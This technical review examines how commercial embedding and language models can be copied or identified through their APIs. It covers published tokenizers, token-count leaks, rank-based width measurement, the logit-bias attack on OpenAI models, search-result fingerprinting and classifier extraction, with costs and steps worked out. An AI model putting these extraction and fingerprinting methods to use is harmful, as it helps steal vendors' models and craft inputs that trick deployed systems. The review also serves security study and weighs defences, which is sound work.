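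Cohere provides the tokenizers for its current models more through its API than through Hugging Face. *A Guide to Tokens and Tokenizers* explains that customers can download a tokenizer or have Cohere's servers tokenize their text. *Get a Model* documents an optional field in API responses that gives a public URL for the tokenizer file. The guide also attributes Cohere's vocabulary to BPE, but the 2023 English model uses a WordPiece tokenizer, so the guide presumably describes the newer models.

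In the guide's one-word example, the tokenizer of Command A Plus, a chat model from May 2026, splits "caterpillar" into three tokens, numbered 74, 2,340 and 107,771. A list with an entry numbered 107,771 can't be BERT's, Llama 2's or the shorter of OpenAI's two, because none of these is that long. If Embed 5's tokenizer matched that of a Command model, the backbone would probably be one of Cohere's own. The company has released the weights of some Command models but could keep others private.

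Cohere is more open about the size of Embed 5. It says the Pro version has about 2.4 billion weights and Fast has 1 billion, both several times as many as BERT large.

### Voyage AI

Voyage is the most explicit of the three companies. It documents that ten of its early models, nine for embeddings and one for reranking search results, use the same tokenizer as Llama 2. Its later models use different tokenizers, which Voyage also publishes. The *voyage-code-3* repository, for instance, contains only the tokenizer, and customers can't download the model itself.

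The early models may not have started from Llama 2, even though they use its tokenizer. The smallest Llama 2 has 7 billion weights, which is large for a product with "lite" in its name. Llama 2 was also built for texts of up to 4,096 tokens, while MongoDB lists a limit of 16,000 for voyage-law-2, the legal model among the ten. Voyage could have extended Llama 2 or used another network with the same tokenizer. TinyLlama is one such network. It is an open model with 1.1 billion weights and Llama 2's design, but a small group of researchers trained its weights from scratch. A thief who tried to copy a product built on TinyLlama by starting from Llama 2 would have the wrong weights, even though the tokenizer matched.

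Voyage's newer tokenizers suggest a link to Alibaba's Qwen models. The sample for voyage-3.5 has the byte-level marks, and a library description on PyPI, the main download site for Python software, puts Qwen's tokenizer in the same class. This match is weak evidence by itself, since Llama 3 and DeepSeek also belong to that class. Docs.rs' *Crate bpe_openai* lists a Voyage 3 word list separately from both of OpenAI's recent ones, which rules out a plain copy of either.

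A stronger clue is the tag "qwen3" on the Hugging Face page for *voyage-4-lite*, a model that Voyage AI sells only as a service. The page has no description, and Hugging Face normally takes such tags from a configuration file that the owner uploads. Programs that load a tokenizer also read this file, so Voyage may have uploaded it only for the tokenizer. But Voyage has credited the Qwen team for voyage-4-nano, the free model in the same series, and the simplest explanation for the tag would be that the two models share an origin.

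The size of voyage-4-nano makes it possible to test the Qwen guess further. Voyage AI gives it 160 million weights in the table of token vectors, which has one row for each entry in the word list, and 180 million in the rest of the network. A conversion of Voyage AI's model for use on customers' own devices has a last layer that turns 1,024 numbers into 2,048, so the network itself is 1,024 wide. That gives

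$$\frac{160{,}000{,}000}{1{,}024}\approx 156{,}000 \text{ entries}$$

The smallest Qwen3 model is also 1,024 wide, and its embedding table has room for 151,936 entries. That makes 155.6 million weights, which rounds to 160 million and matches voyage-4-nano. But the rest of the Qwen network has about 440 million weights, while the rest of voyage-4-nano has 180 million, so Voyage can't have made voyage-4-nano by fine-tuning the whole Qwen model. It may have removed more than half of the layers, or trained a smaller network of the same design. A thief who correctly guessed "Qwen3" would still need to know how Voyage made the smaller network.

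### OpenAI and Google

*How to count tokens with Tiktoken* (OpenAI, 2022, later updated) lists cl100k_base as the tokenizer for the embedding models text-embedding-ada-002, text-embedding-3-small and text-embedding-3-large, and for GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo. The embedding models could plausibly have started from a relative of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, but OpenAI may instead have trained separate networks and used its standard tokenizer for convenience.

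The difference hardly matters to a thief, because OpenAI has not released weights for any model that uses that token list. Its downloadable gpt-oss models use a different list, o200k_harmony. The public models with the most similar tokenizers are Llama 3 and Qwen, which reuse much of OpenAI's list but none of its weights. OpenAI can therefore publish this tokenizer at little risk, since a thief who identifies the model family from it still has no weights to download.

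Google is in a similar position because it has named Gemini as the backbone of its embedding models, so the tokenizer can reveal little more. Google has also made the Gemini 2.0 tokenizer public by using it in its downloadable Gemma 3 models. It is a SentencePiece tokenizer with about 262,000 entries. Gemini Embedding 2 is newer and may use a different one. Someone copying the model could try Gemma as a substitute backbone, but its weights differ from Gemini's.

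### Input limits and vector sizes

A thief can combine the tokenizer with two numbers that every vendor publishes, the longest input and the length of the vector.

| Model | Tokenizer | Longest input (tokens) | Numbers per vector | Suggested backbone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere embed-english-v3.0 | BERT's, to all appearances | 512 | 1,024 | BERT large or a relative |
| Cohere embed-english-light-v3.0 | same file size | 512 | 384 | a smaller relative of BERT |
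| voyage-4-nano | Qwen3's size | 32,000 | up to 2,048 | a reduced Qwen3 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | cl100k_base | 8,192 | up to 3,072 | an unreleased OpenAI model |

The limit of 512 tokens pointed to BERT in 2023, but Facebook's RoBERTa large and its multilingual relative XLM-RoBERTa large have practically the same limit and the same width of 1,024. Cohere's multilingual model of that generation also has a limit of 512 and returns 1,024 numbers, although BERT's English word list would suit few of its hundred or so languages. A thief who knew only the limit and the width could not tell which of these networks to download, but one who also had the word list could rule out RoBERTa.

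The vector size has become a poorer clue since then. Cohere offers Embed 5 in six sizes from 256 to 2,048 numbers. Voyage-4-nano has four sizes, and the largest is twice the width of the backbone. Vendors vary the size by training the model so that the first numbers in the vector carry most of the information, or by adding a final layer that changes the vector's length. A vendor can also set the input limit below what the backbone can handle, so a short limit doesn't rule out a backbone that accepts longer inputs.

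### Why vendors publish tokenizers

When a vendor charges by the token, customers need to be able to count tokens themselves, both to estimate what a job will cost before running it and to check the vendor's count. Voyage gives both reasons for publishing its tokenizers.

Customers also need the tokenizers to compare prices. Voyage estimates that its tokenizers produce 1.1 to 1.2 times as many tokens as OpenAI's for the same text. At equal prices per token, a Voyage customer would pay 10 to 20% more. The estimate may date from Voyage's early models, but a customer with both tokenizers can measure the ratio on their own documents.

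The other main use is to stay within the input limit. If a text is too long, an API either rejects it or cuts off the end, which then has no effect on the vector. OpenAI's *Calculating/approximating tokens for an embedding* tells customers to count tokens first for this reason. People who search long documents split them into passages in advance and want each one to fit. In *Tokenizer*, a question on Voyage's forum, a customer asks exactly which Llama 2 tokenizer the company uses, so as to use it in a program that splits documents.

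Customers can count tokens on the vendor's servers, but this is slower than counting them locally. Cohere's *Tokenize* describes such a service, which accepts up to 65,536 characters at a time. According to Cohere's guide, the extra network call adds delay, and customers commonly ask for tokenizers that work without the API.

### What token counts give away

A vendor could remove the tokenizer file and still reveal most of what it contains. API replies often include the number of tokens, because the customer is paying for them. The sample reply in OpenAI's embedding guide reports 5 tokens next to the vector. Different tokenizers give different counts for the same text, as these examples from OpenAI's token guide show:

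| Text | r50k_base | p50k_base | cl100k_base | o200k_base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| antidisestablishmentarianism | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 + 2 = 4 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| お誕生日おめでとう ("happy birthday") | 14 | 14 | 9 | 8 |

A thief who gets a count of 9 for the Japanese greeting can rule out three of the four. The first two lists give the same counts here because they are nearly identical for ordinary text, but they differ on computer code, so a few lines of code would tell them apart. With several hundred varied texts, a thief could compare an API's counts with those of every public tokenizer, and only the right one or a close variant would match on every text.

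The vendor may add hidden tokens to each text, such as an instruction or a start marker. If the number of hidden tokens stays the same, the thief can work around them by comparing counts. Suppose a text counts as 12 tokens, and as 13 after the thief adds " Mediterranean" at the end. Then the tokenizer almost certainly has that word as a single entry. If the count rises to 14, it doesn't. Ten thousand such tests at ten tokens each would cost 1.3 cents at the price of OpenAI's larger model.

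Input limits leak the same information even if the vendor reports no token counts. If the API silently cuts off long texts, the thief can start with a test phrase, follow it with a repeated short word, and find the point after which more words stop changing the vector. The more tokens the phrase uses, the fewer repeated words fit before that point. With a limit of 512 tokens, each attempt costs almost nothing, while a limit of 32,000 would make the process slower.

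Token counts identify a tokenizer only if it is already public, so withdrawing the tokenizer file does little to protect a vendor that borrowed its vocabulary. If the vendor built its own vocabulary, a thief would find no match and could work out many of the entries, but would have no base model to go with them.

### Copying without the target's tokenizer

All of this helps a thief only to guess the backbone. The training itself doesn't use the target's tokenizer. For a text *x*, let *T* be the target's tokenizer and *F* its network, and let *T′* and *F′* be the thief's. The cosine loss for that text is then

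$$L(x)=-\cos\big(F(T(x)),\,F'(T'(x))\big)$$

The target model's tokenizer affects the copy only through the vectors the thief has already bought. The training loss compares only these vectors with the copy's own, so the thief doesn't have to match tokens between the two models, even if the target splits a sentence into 14 tokens and the copy splits it into 17.

A different tokenizer is a bigger obstacle when copying a chat model from its token probabilities than when copying an embedding model. A chat model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary each time it chooses the next one. If the target's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and that of the thief's model has 30,522, the two sets of probabilities don't line up, and the models also split the text into different tokens. The thief would need the same tokenizer or a way to translate between the two.

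The Waterloo group's results support this. Their BERT-based copy, which used a WordPiece tokenizer, retained about the same share of the original model's search quality when it imitated OpenAI's model, which has a byte-level tokenizer, as when it imitated Cohere's.

A poor tokenizer can still limit the copy. The BERT version that the Waterloo group used ignores capital letters, so it can't distinguish "Turkey exports" from "turkey exports". OpenAI's tokenizer can, and its model may give the country and the bird different vectors. The thief has to produce one vector for both. If the target's two vectors have a cosine similarity of *c*, the best compromise lies halfway between them and has a similarity to each of

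$$\sqrt{\frac{1+c}{2}}$$

For *c* = 0.8 this is 0.95, no matter how long training lasts. BERT also replaces characters missing from its list with a single "unknown" token, which would be a bigger problem for texts full of emoji or rare Chinese characters.

The thief needs a tokenizer that keeps these distinctions, but it doesn't have to be the target's. Any public model with a byte-level tokenizer would work, including several from makers unconnected to the vendor. Attaching the target's tokenizer to an unrelated backbone would be a bad idea, because the thief would then have to retrain the backbone's token vectors.

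## Identifying a hidden embedding model from its outputs

A vendor that withdraws its tokenizer still has to return vectors, which carry information about the model that produced them. Researchers have identified public models, in their released form, from very little output, in one case a single vector. They have also measured the hidden width of commercial language models. It is much less clear whether anyone can recognise a public base model after a vendor has fine-tuned it privately.

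If a vendor resold a public model under a new name, a customer could identify it by running a few sentences through both models and checking whether the vectors match. Identification is harder when the attacker has a vector without its text or sees only search results, or when the vendor has changed the model.

### Reading the digits of a vector

*Identifying Embedding Models from Raw Numerical Values* (Xiao, 2026) describes a classifier from Jina AI, a maker of embedding models. The classifier takes a single vector, without the source text, and identifies the model that produced it. It is a small transformer with four layers and about 800,000 weights.

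The identification method treats each number as a string of characters. The number −0.1234 becomes seven tokens: a minus sign, a zero, a decimal point and four digits. The 15-entry vocabulary consists of the ten digits, the minus sign, the decimal point and three markers. A vector of 1,024 numbers becomes about 7,700 tokens. Sorting the numbers into bins would use fewer tokens, but different models' values fall in different ranges, so no single set of bins suits them all.

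For training data, Xiao ran 10,000 texts in several languages through more than 25 models. Many of these models accept an instruction that names the task, and Xiao counted each combination of model and instruction as a class, for a total of 68. The classifier learned from 7,000 vectors per class and then named the right class for 87% of the remaining vectors, compared with the 1.5% expected from random guessing.

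Vector length explains little of this. The 68 classes have only five different vector lengths, so guessing at random among the classes with the right length would be correct about 7% of the time (5 in 68).

The classifier had the most trouble telling apart task variants of the same model, especially the four variants of the smallest Qwen3 embedding model. It separated different families, such as BGE, Jina, E5 and Nomic, much more easily. Confusing two variants matters little to a thief because both come from almost the same network, so the 87% figure understates how often the classifier found the right model.

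Xiao attributes the family signature to the architecture and the training method, but the families correspond to makers rather than backbones. BGE-M3 and jina-embeddings-v3 both started from XLM-RoBERTa large, and the classifier still recognised the classification variant of jina-embeddings-v3 perfectly. Much of the signature must therefore come from what each maker did after choosing the backbone, so it helps to identify a finished model but not the backbone it started from.

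### Comparing search results

Many companies build a search engine or chatbot on an embedding model and never show the vectors. In *Embedding Inference Attack*, researchers at the Université du Québec à Montréal identify the model from the retrieved documents alone, without their order or scores. The attacker needs a list of candidate models and a copy of the document collection, which is realistic for services that search public material.

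The attacker sends the service a question and gets back a set *S* of *k* documents. They then run the same question through each candidate on their own copy, which gives a set *C*, and compute the Jaccard index:

$$J=\frac{|S\cap C|}{|S\cup C|}$$

The index is 1 if the sets are identical. The attacker strikes out every candidate with a lower value and asks another question, until one candidate is left. For example, with *k* = 3 and documents identified by number:

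| | Service | Candidate A | Candidate B | Candidate C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 4, 9, 17 | 9, 4, 17 | 4, 9, 22 | 4, 9, 17 |
| Jaccard index | | 1 | 2/4 = 0.5 | 1 |
| Question 2 | 3, 8, 40 | 3, 8, 40 | – | 3, 11, 40 |
| Jaccard index | | 1 | – | 2/4 = 0.5 |

The first question eliminates B and the second eliminates C, so the service is using A.

The researchers tested 13 open models on 7,433 MS MARCO passages, using a small language model to write a question for each passage. When each search returned three documents, 1,249 of the questions (17%) distinguished all 13 models. With five documents, the number rose to 4,547 (61%), because models are more likely to differ somewhere in a longer list. An attacker doesn't need such a question, since a few ordinary ones usually rule out every model but the right one. All 11 random strings of letters that the researchers tried also distinguished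 every model.

They also tried a reranker, a second model that re-sorts the first 25 results. The number of separating questions rose to 1,860 at *k* = 3. They count this as an improvement for the attacker, but it may not be one, because the count covers only wrong candidates. A reranker changes what the service returns, so the right candidate would often fail to match too.

The main defence they tested is a similarity threshold, under which the service drops any document whose cosine similarity with the query is too low. The search scores below are MRR@10, which averages 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant result.

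| Threshold | Separating questions, *k* = 3 | Separating questions, *k* = 5 | Search score, all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | Search score, e5-large-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1,249 | 4,547 | 0.305 | 0.359 |
| 0.25 | 1,247 | 4,545 | 0.305 | 0.359 |
| 0.50 | 580 | 2,244 | 0.305 | 0.359 |
| 0.60 | 194 | 721 | 0.300 | 0.359 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 35 | 0.209 | 0.359 |

A threshold of 0.50 stops the random strings completely without lowering these two models' search scores. But 580 ordinary questions still work, and an attacker can find them in advance by running the candidate models on their own computer. At 0.75 the defence is strong, but all-MiniLM-L6-v2 loses almost a third of its search score, and Google's multilingual model LaBSE, already poor at this task, stops finding anything. The model e5-large-v2 gives almost every pair of texts a high similarity, so the threshold removes almost none of its results.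 Its search score therefore doesn't fall, but the threshold would hide very little about the model.

None of this helps a company that sells the vectors themselves, because its customers can build a search engine on any collection without setting a threshold.

### Models that the attacker has never seen

The elimination method assumes that the hidden model is on the attacker's list. Garra, Ben-Tov and Sharif drop that assumption in *The TellTail of Embeddings* (2026). They tested 53 models but gave the attacker only 19, so the correct answer for the other 34 was "unknown". One of the 19 was OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, which the attacker could use only through the API.

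Their simpler method sends 20 ordinary questions and accepts a candidate only if it returns the same passages as the hidden model for every question. It works much better if all the questions are about one subject, in their case Harry Potter, because many passages then fit each question about equally well and models differ in which they rank highest. With five unordered passages per question, the attacker was right for about 95% of the models. With questions on random subjects, the figure never exceeded 58%, even with 50 passages, which is below the 64% an attacker would score by always answering "unknown".

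The second method makes questions that match unrelated passages under only one model. It adds 30 tokens of gibberish to an innocent question, for example one about George Washington. An optimiser picks the gibberish so that, under one candidate model, the vector of the whole text is close to the vectors of passages about Harry Potter. The optimiser may not use words from those passages or words close to them in meaning, because such words would bring the text closer to the same passages under every model.

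With the intended model, an average of 90 of the first 100 results were about Harry Potter, compared with 4 for other models. This difference is large enough to show in a chatbot's answer. Using only the answers to 190 questions, the attacker was right for 49 of the 53 models (92.5%). With three unordered passages and 400 questions, the attacker was right for 50 (94.3%). In a test on Open WebUI, a popular program for chatting with one's own documents, the score fell to 44, because the attacker missed three of the 19 known models and gave a false name to six of the 34 unknown ones.

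Garra and colleagues conclude that hiding an embedding model behind an opaque system gives "little protection". This is right for public models and for commercial ones that an attacker can also buy, but it doesn't follow for the base model, because their method is designed to reject related models. Several of the 34 unknown models are closely related to known ones. For example, stella_en_400M_v5 is a further-trained version of gte-large-en-v1.5, which was on the attacker's list. In the tests where the service showed its passages, the special questions led to only two false identifications. The attacker mistook the first version of the Nomic model for version 1.5, and gte-base for bge-base.

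Garra and colleagues can't explain the second mistake. Both models have BERT base's design and vocabulary, so a common backbone is a possible cause. But e5-base, which was also on the list, has both too, and the attacker did not confuse gte-base with it.

### A public encoder inside a private service

*Pre-trained Encoder Inference* (Fu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) examines a case closer to that of a vendor that builds on someone else's network. A company downloads a public image encoder, which turns a picture into a vector, and trains a small private classifier on those vectors. Customers see only the final label.

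The attack resembles the one with gibberish questions. For each candidate encoder, the attacker takes an ordinary photograph and gradually changes a picture of random noise until that encoder gives both nearly the same vector. Any other encoder still gives the two pictures different vectors. The attacker sends both to the service. If the service uses the candidate encoder, its private classifier receives nearly the same input twice and should return the same label, whatever its task is.

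Fu and colleagues made 50 such pictures per candidate. The candidate's score *ζᵢ* is the share that got the same label as their photograph, and the attacker compares it with the scores of all candidates:

$$z_i=\frac{\zeta_i-\text{mean}(\zeta)}{\text{SD}(\zeta)}$$

An encoder is named only if it is the only candidate with a *z* above 1.7. With six candidates, *z* can't exceed 2.04. For one service built on a ResNet-50 from Hugging Face, pictures made for that encoder matched 50% of the time, compared with 10 to 16% for pictures made for the other five.

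Researchers built 18 services from six encoders and three tasks. Their attack identified the encoder in 16 of them and named none in the other two. When they removed the correct encoder from the list of candidates for six of the services, the attack named a wrong encoder once. It also identified the image encoder inside LLaVA, an open chatbot that accepts pictures. Testing each candidate took about a million queries, which would cost at most $100 at commercial prices.

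Knowing the encoder helped a thief make a much closer copy. Fu and colleagues copied the services that used the Hugging Face ResNet-50 by sending them 50,000 unrelated photographs and training a new classifier on the answers. When the service returned its scores for every label, a copy with the right encoder agreed with the target on 98% of test images in the easiest task, which had ten kinds of object. A copy built on a different encoder, OpenAI's CLIP, agreed on 74%. For photographs of 101 dishes, the figures were 76% and 24%.

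However, this experiment gave the thief the best possible case, because the companies in it used the encoder exactly as they had downloaded it. A thief who identified the encoder already had most of the target model. An embedding vendor that trained only a new last layer on top of an unchanged BERT would be just as exposed. Google and other vendors fine-tune the backbone itself, so no public network produces the same internal vectors as their models.

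### Measuring the hidden width

If a vendor's last layer is linear and outputs vectors with more dimensions than it receives, customers can still use linear algebra to work out the backbone's width from the embeddings.

Suppose the backbone produces a hidden vector *h* of *w* numbers for each text. The last layer multiplies it by a table of weights *W* to get *d* numbers, with *d* larger than *w*, and the service scales the result to length 1. Put the finished vectors of *n* texts into a matrix *T*, one per row, and the hidden vectors into a matrix *H*. Then

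$$T=D\,H\,W^{\top},\qquad \operatorname{rank}(T)=\operatorname{rank}(HW^{\top})\le w$$

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in which its rows vary. *H* has only *w* columns, so no product that contains it can have a rank higher than *w*. The scaling, *D*, multiplies each row by a nonzero number. This changes the row's length but not the space that the rows span, so the rank stays the same.

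For example, suppose the last layer turns two hidden numbers (*a*, *b*) into three, (*a*, *b*, *a* + *b*). Scaling a vector to length 1 multiplies all three by the same factor, so the third is still the sum of the first two. Someone who collected these vectors would find that they all lie in one plane and conclude that the last layer computes them from only two numbers.

Real vectors contain rounding errors, which push the strict rank up to *d*. The customer therefore computes the singular values of *T*, which measure how far the rows extend in each independent direction, and looks for the point where they drop sharply to near zero. The number of singular values before the drop is normally a lower bound on the width, because a network may not use all its directions. If the layer adds a constant to every vector, the rank can be one higher.

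Voyage AI's small open model has a known width of 1,024 but returns vectors of up to 2,048 numbers, so those vectors should have a rank of about 1,024. A customer would need slightly more than 3,072 full-length vectors to test whether OpenAI's larger model has a width below 3,072. Embedding 4,000 texts of ten tokens each costs half a cent.

The method fails if the backbone is at least as wide as the vector, because then there is no drop to find. It also doesn't identify the backbone, because unrelated backbones often have the same width.

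### The width of OpenAI's language models

The best-known use of this argument was against language models. A language model's last layer turns the hidden vector into one score for each token in its vocabulary, often about 100,000 scores. A matrix of these scores collected from many inputs also has a rank no higher than the hidden width. Two groups independently published this use of the argument in March 2024.

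Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, had OpenAI's permission to try it on five of its models. The API did not return all the scores. It returned the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens and let customers add a number to the score of any token they chose. The researchers added a large number *B* to four tokens at a time, which pushed them into the top five beside the token *R* that was already first. If *z* is a token's true score and *y* the log-probability that the API returned, then

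$$z_i-z_R=(y_i-y_R)-B$$

They worked through the vocabulary four tokens at a time to recover every score for one prompt, up to a constant. They then repeated this for more prompts than the model has hidden dimensions, which gave them a matrix whose rank they could measure.

They found that OpenAI's ada had a width of 1,024 and babbage 2,048, using $1 and $2 worth of queries respectively. The newer babbage-002 had a width of 1,536. They also measured two GPT-3.5 Turbo models, for $200 and $800. OpenAI confirmed all five widths but asked them not to publish the last two. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), who were under no such agreement, estimated the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo at about 4,096 in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*.

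The method measured the width of five out of six open models to within one dimension. The exception was GPT-2 Small, which has a width of 768, but the method measured 757. Carlini and colleagues found that the model actually uses only 757 directions.

They warned the affected companies in December 2023. According to their blog post, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Google changed its API after the usual 90 days and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Both limited requests that add to tokens' scores and also return log-probabilities. In *Logit_bias does not work now*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a customer noticed that adding to the scores still influenced which token the model picked but no longer changed the log-probabilities. The change makes the attack more expensive but does not rule it out. Anthropic had never let customers add to the scores, so this attack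 did not work on its models.

Language model companies fixed this problem by restricting an optional feature that few customers needed. An embedding vendor can't withhold the vector, which is its whole product, but it can change the last layer, for instance by adding decoy dimensions that make the network look wider than it is.

Finlayson and colleagues also point out that the set of directions a model uses is a signature of that model, so customers can check whether a company has swapped models. The signature comes from the last layer. In an embedding model like Google's, that layer starts from random weights and only the vendor has it, so its directions match no public backbone.

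### Recognising the backbone under a private fine-tune

Both the Jina classifier and the elimination method choose from a list of finished models, but a thief who wants a matched backbone needs to know which public network the vendor started from. To test whether the vectors reveal this, a researcher could fine-tune several public backbones in secret, with as much data as a vendor uses, and see whether someone with only the vectors could identify each model's backbone. Nobody appears to have published such a test for text embedding models.

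The closest evidence concerns image generators. In an experiment reported in *Fingerprints Run in the Family* (2026), researchers fine-tuned several generators on either 1,200 photographs or 1,221 cartoon illustrations, then compared the fingerprints of the fine-tuned models with those of the known base models. The closest match was the true base model at 10 of 12 checkpoints. The base model accounted for 61% of the variance in features designed for forensic work and the training style for 24%, but style mattered more in features that describe what a picture shows.

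The image result shows that a base model can remain recognisable after very light fine-tuning, on a thousand or so pictures. Embedding vendors train on millions of pairs, with the express aim of rearranging the vectors, and this may remove any trace of the base model. The result also depended on low-level features of the pictures, and it isn't obvious what the equivalent would be in a vector.

The evidence from text models is weaker. *Embedding Inference Attack* summarises a 2024 comparison by Caspari and colleagues, which found that models from the same family rank a whole collection of about 3,600 passages similarly. The similarity was low and erratic in the first ten results. A thief with API access can rank a whole collection and so use the stronger signal. But models from one family usually share a maker and much of their training data as well as a backbone, and the comparison doesn't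 separate their effects.

A thief may not need to identify the backbone before copying the model. They can buy one set of vectors, briefly train a copy from each plausible public backbone, and continue with whichever does best. Ten trials like the Waterloo group's $11 run on 100,000 Cohere vectors would cost a little over $100. The backbone that does best might be a better network in general rather than the one the vendor used, but that hardly matters to a thief who wants a good copy. This method can't identify a backbone whose weights are private, such as Gemini.

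## Stolen classifiers: does knowing the architecture help?

A thief who can't identify the target's backbone has to start the copy from a different one. Nobody appears to have measured how much worse this makes the copy when the target is a commercial embedding model, because Tamber and colleagues used only thief models from the BERT family. But researchers have measured it for classifiers, which sort texts or pictures into fixed categories and return either the chosen category or a probability for each one. In most of their experiments, matching the target's backbone improved the copy by a few percentage points, and the thief could gain as much by choosing a stronger network. Matching mattered more when the thief wanted to make the target misclassify inputs, or when the vendor had used a public backbone without changing it.

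### Copies of BERT classifiers

Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019), in *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, fine-tuned BERT for several language tasks and then copied their own models using only the outputs. They made queries by altering Wikipedia text to fit the task. In MNLI, one of the tasks, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In SQuAD, it finds the words in a paragraph that answer a question. At commercial prices, the queries would have cost about $388 for MNLI and $115 for SQuAD.

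In *Model Extraction and Adversarial Transferability, Your BERT is Vulnerable!*, He, Lyu and colleagues (2021) tried both sizes of BERT as the target and both as the copy on AG News, a task of sorting news stories into four topics. They also tested how often texts designed to trick the copy would trick the target. In the table, the first three columns of scores show how well the copy does the task, and the last shows the share of these texts that tricked the target.

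| Target | Thief | MNLI, accuracy | SQuAD, F1 | AG News, accuracy | AG News, tricks that worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT large | BERT large | 77.8% | 86.1 | 91.0% | 59.3% |
| BERT large | BERT base | 72.5% | 81.2 | 89.9% | 42.7% |
| BERT base | BERT large | 76.3% | 84.2 | 90.7% | 37.2% |
| BERT base | BERT base | 75.7% | 83.0 | 90.5% | 47.5% |
| *Gain from matching* | | 2.4 | 1.9 | 0.5 | 13.5 |
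| *Gain from a larger thief* | | 3.0 | 3.1 | 0.7 | 3.2 |

The last two rows come from averaging the four rows above them. If *S*(*t*, *a*) is the score when thief *a* copies target *t*, with *L* for BERT large and *B* for BERT base, then

$$\text{gain from matching}=\frac{S(L,L)+S(B,B)}{2}-\frac{S(L,B)+S(B,L)}{2}$$

$$\text{gain from a larger thief}=\frac{S(L,L)+S(B,L)}{2}-\frac{S(L,B)+S(B,B)}{2}$$

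In the matching rows, the thief's model and the target had the same architecture and started from the same published weights. On all three tasks, matching improved the copy less than using a larger model did. Even when the target was BERT base, BERT large made a slightly better copy than BERT base did. Krishna and colleagues call matching the architecture "a secondary concern".

If Cohere did build its model from BERT large, the Waterloo group's BERT base thief corresponds to the second row, where the thief did worst on the task of all four rows. Switching the thief to BERT large gained 5.3 points on MNLI, but the Waterloo thief would have benefited from the larger network as well as from matching Cohere's architecture.

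A strong network from another family did better still. Krishna and colleagues copied the BERT large question-answering model with XLNet-large, which has a different design, weights and tokenizer (SentencePiece). The XLNet copy scored 89.2 and the BERT large copy 86.1. When they trained both networks on the real questions and answers, XLNet scored 92.8 and BERT large 90.6. XLNet's lead was no smaller when it learned from a BERT model, so the mismatch between the two models did no visible harm.

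A thief with no pretrained network did much worse. QANet, a small network that started from random weights, scored 79.5 when it was trained on the target's answers to real questions, but only 58.9 with the Wikipedia queries. A thief therefore needs a good public backbone, but not necessarily the target's, so a vendor that hides its own backbone doesn't stop the thief from downloading another.

### Tricking the target

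To trick a target classifier, He and colleagues found the words that most influenced its copy's decision, put typing errors in them, and sent the altered texts to the target. When the copy was built on BERT large, 59.3% of the altered texts tricked a BERT large target, but only 37.2% tricked a BERT base target. When the copy was built on BERT base, 47.5% tricked the BERT base target, although this copy was slightly less accurate than the BERT large one.

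They also used a BERT base thief against targets from other families. The accuracy of the copy hardly changed, while the success of the tricks varied a lot:

| Target | Accuracy of the BERT base copy | Tricks that worked |
|---|---|---|
| BERT base | 90.5% | 47.5% |
| BERT large | 89.9% | 42.7% |
| RoBERTa base | 89.5% | 36.4% |
| XLNet base | 89.3% | 34.4% |
| XLNet large | 89.7% | 32.7% |
| RoBERTa large | 89.7% | 27.7% |

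RoBERTa base has practically the same design as BERT base, but Facebook trained its weights separately and gave it a byte-level tokenizer. The copy lost only one point of accuracy, but the success rate of the tricks fell by 11 points. A thief who guessed only the architecture would therefore have missed most of the benefit. However, some of the fall may be because RoBERTa is harder to trick with typing errors.

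These results cover only one dataset and one kind of trick, but they suggest that keeping the backbone secret may hinder someone trying to manipulate search results more than it hinders a competitor who only wants a good model.

### Targets trained from scratch

If a vendor trained its network from random weights, no public backbone could match it. Atli, Szyller and colleagues (2019) found in *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* that such networks were much harder to copy. Some of the networks they tried to copy started from ResNet-34, an image network pretrained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labelled photographs. Others were small networks trained from scratch. The thief sent each target 100,000 ImageNet photographs, received a probability for every category, and trained a copy that started from either ResNet-34 or VGG16, another pretrained network. CIFAR-10, which appears below,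 contains tiny pictures of ten kinds of animals and vehicles.

| Task | Target | Target's accuracy | ResNet-34 copy | VGG16 copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | pretrained ResNet-34 | 98.1% | 94.8% | 90.1% |
| Traffic signs | 5 layers, from scratch | 91.5% | 54.5% | 56.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | pretrained ResNet-34 | 94.6% | 88.2% | 82.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 9 layers, from scratch | 84.5% | 61.4% | 64.7% |

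On the pretrained ResNet-34 targets, the ResNet-34 copy scored about 5 points higher than the VGG16 copy. On the small targets trained from scratch, it scored 2 or 3 points lower, so ResNet-34 was not simply the better network for copying. This is good evidence that matching the architecture helps. But both copies scored far more than 5 points lower on the small targets than on the pretrained ones, so something other than the mismatch between ResNet-34 and VGG16 must explain most of that drop.

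Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025), in *Attackers Can Do Better*, examined the same question and concluded that training from scratch does not protect a model. They trained three targets on CIFAR-10. SimpleNet, a network with about 5 million weights, and one ResNet-34 were trained from scratch, while a second ResNet-34 started from ImageNet weights. They ran 180 attacks against each target, varying the thief's architecture, the source and number of pictures, and the way of choosing them. The thief received only labels from the target.

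The table gives the fidelity of the copies after 45,000 queries with pictures from CIFAR-10 itself.

| Thief | SimpleNet target | ResNet-34 target, from scratch | ResNet-34 target, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleNet, from scratch | 90.61% | 91.41% | 90.33% |
| ResNet-18, pretrained | 91.71% | 93.40% | 95.44% |
| ResNet-34, pretrained | 91.95% | 93.50% | 96.84% |
| *Target's accuracy* | *91.76%* | *93.61%* | *97.14%* |

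A pretrained ResNet-34 copied a SimpleNet slightly better than another SimpleNet did. It was also more accurate at the task, at 96.29% compared with 90.27% for the SimpleNet copy and 91.76% for the target, so a competitor would prefer the copy with the mismatched architecture.

The strong thief's lead was much larger with fewer queries. After 1,000 queries, the ResNet-34 copy of SimpleNet had a fidelity of 80.01%, compared with 50.39% for the SimpleNet copy. The SimpleNet thief needed 10,000 queries to reach the level that the ResNet-34 copy reached with 1,000.

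### Why the two studies disagree

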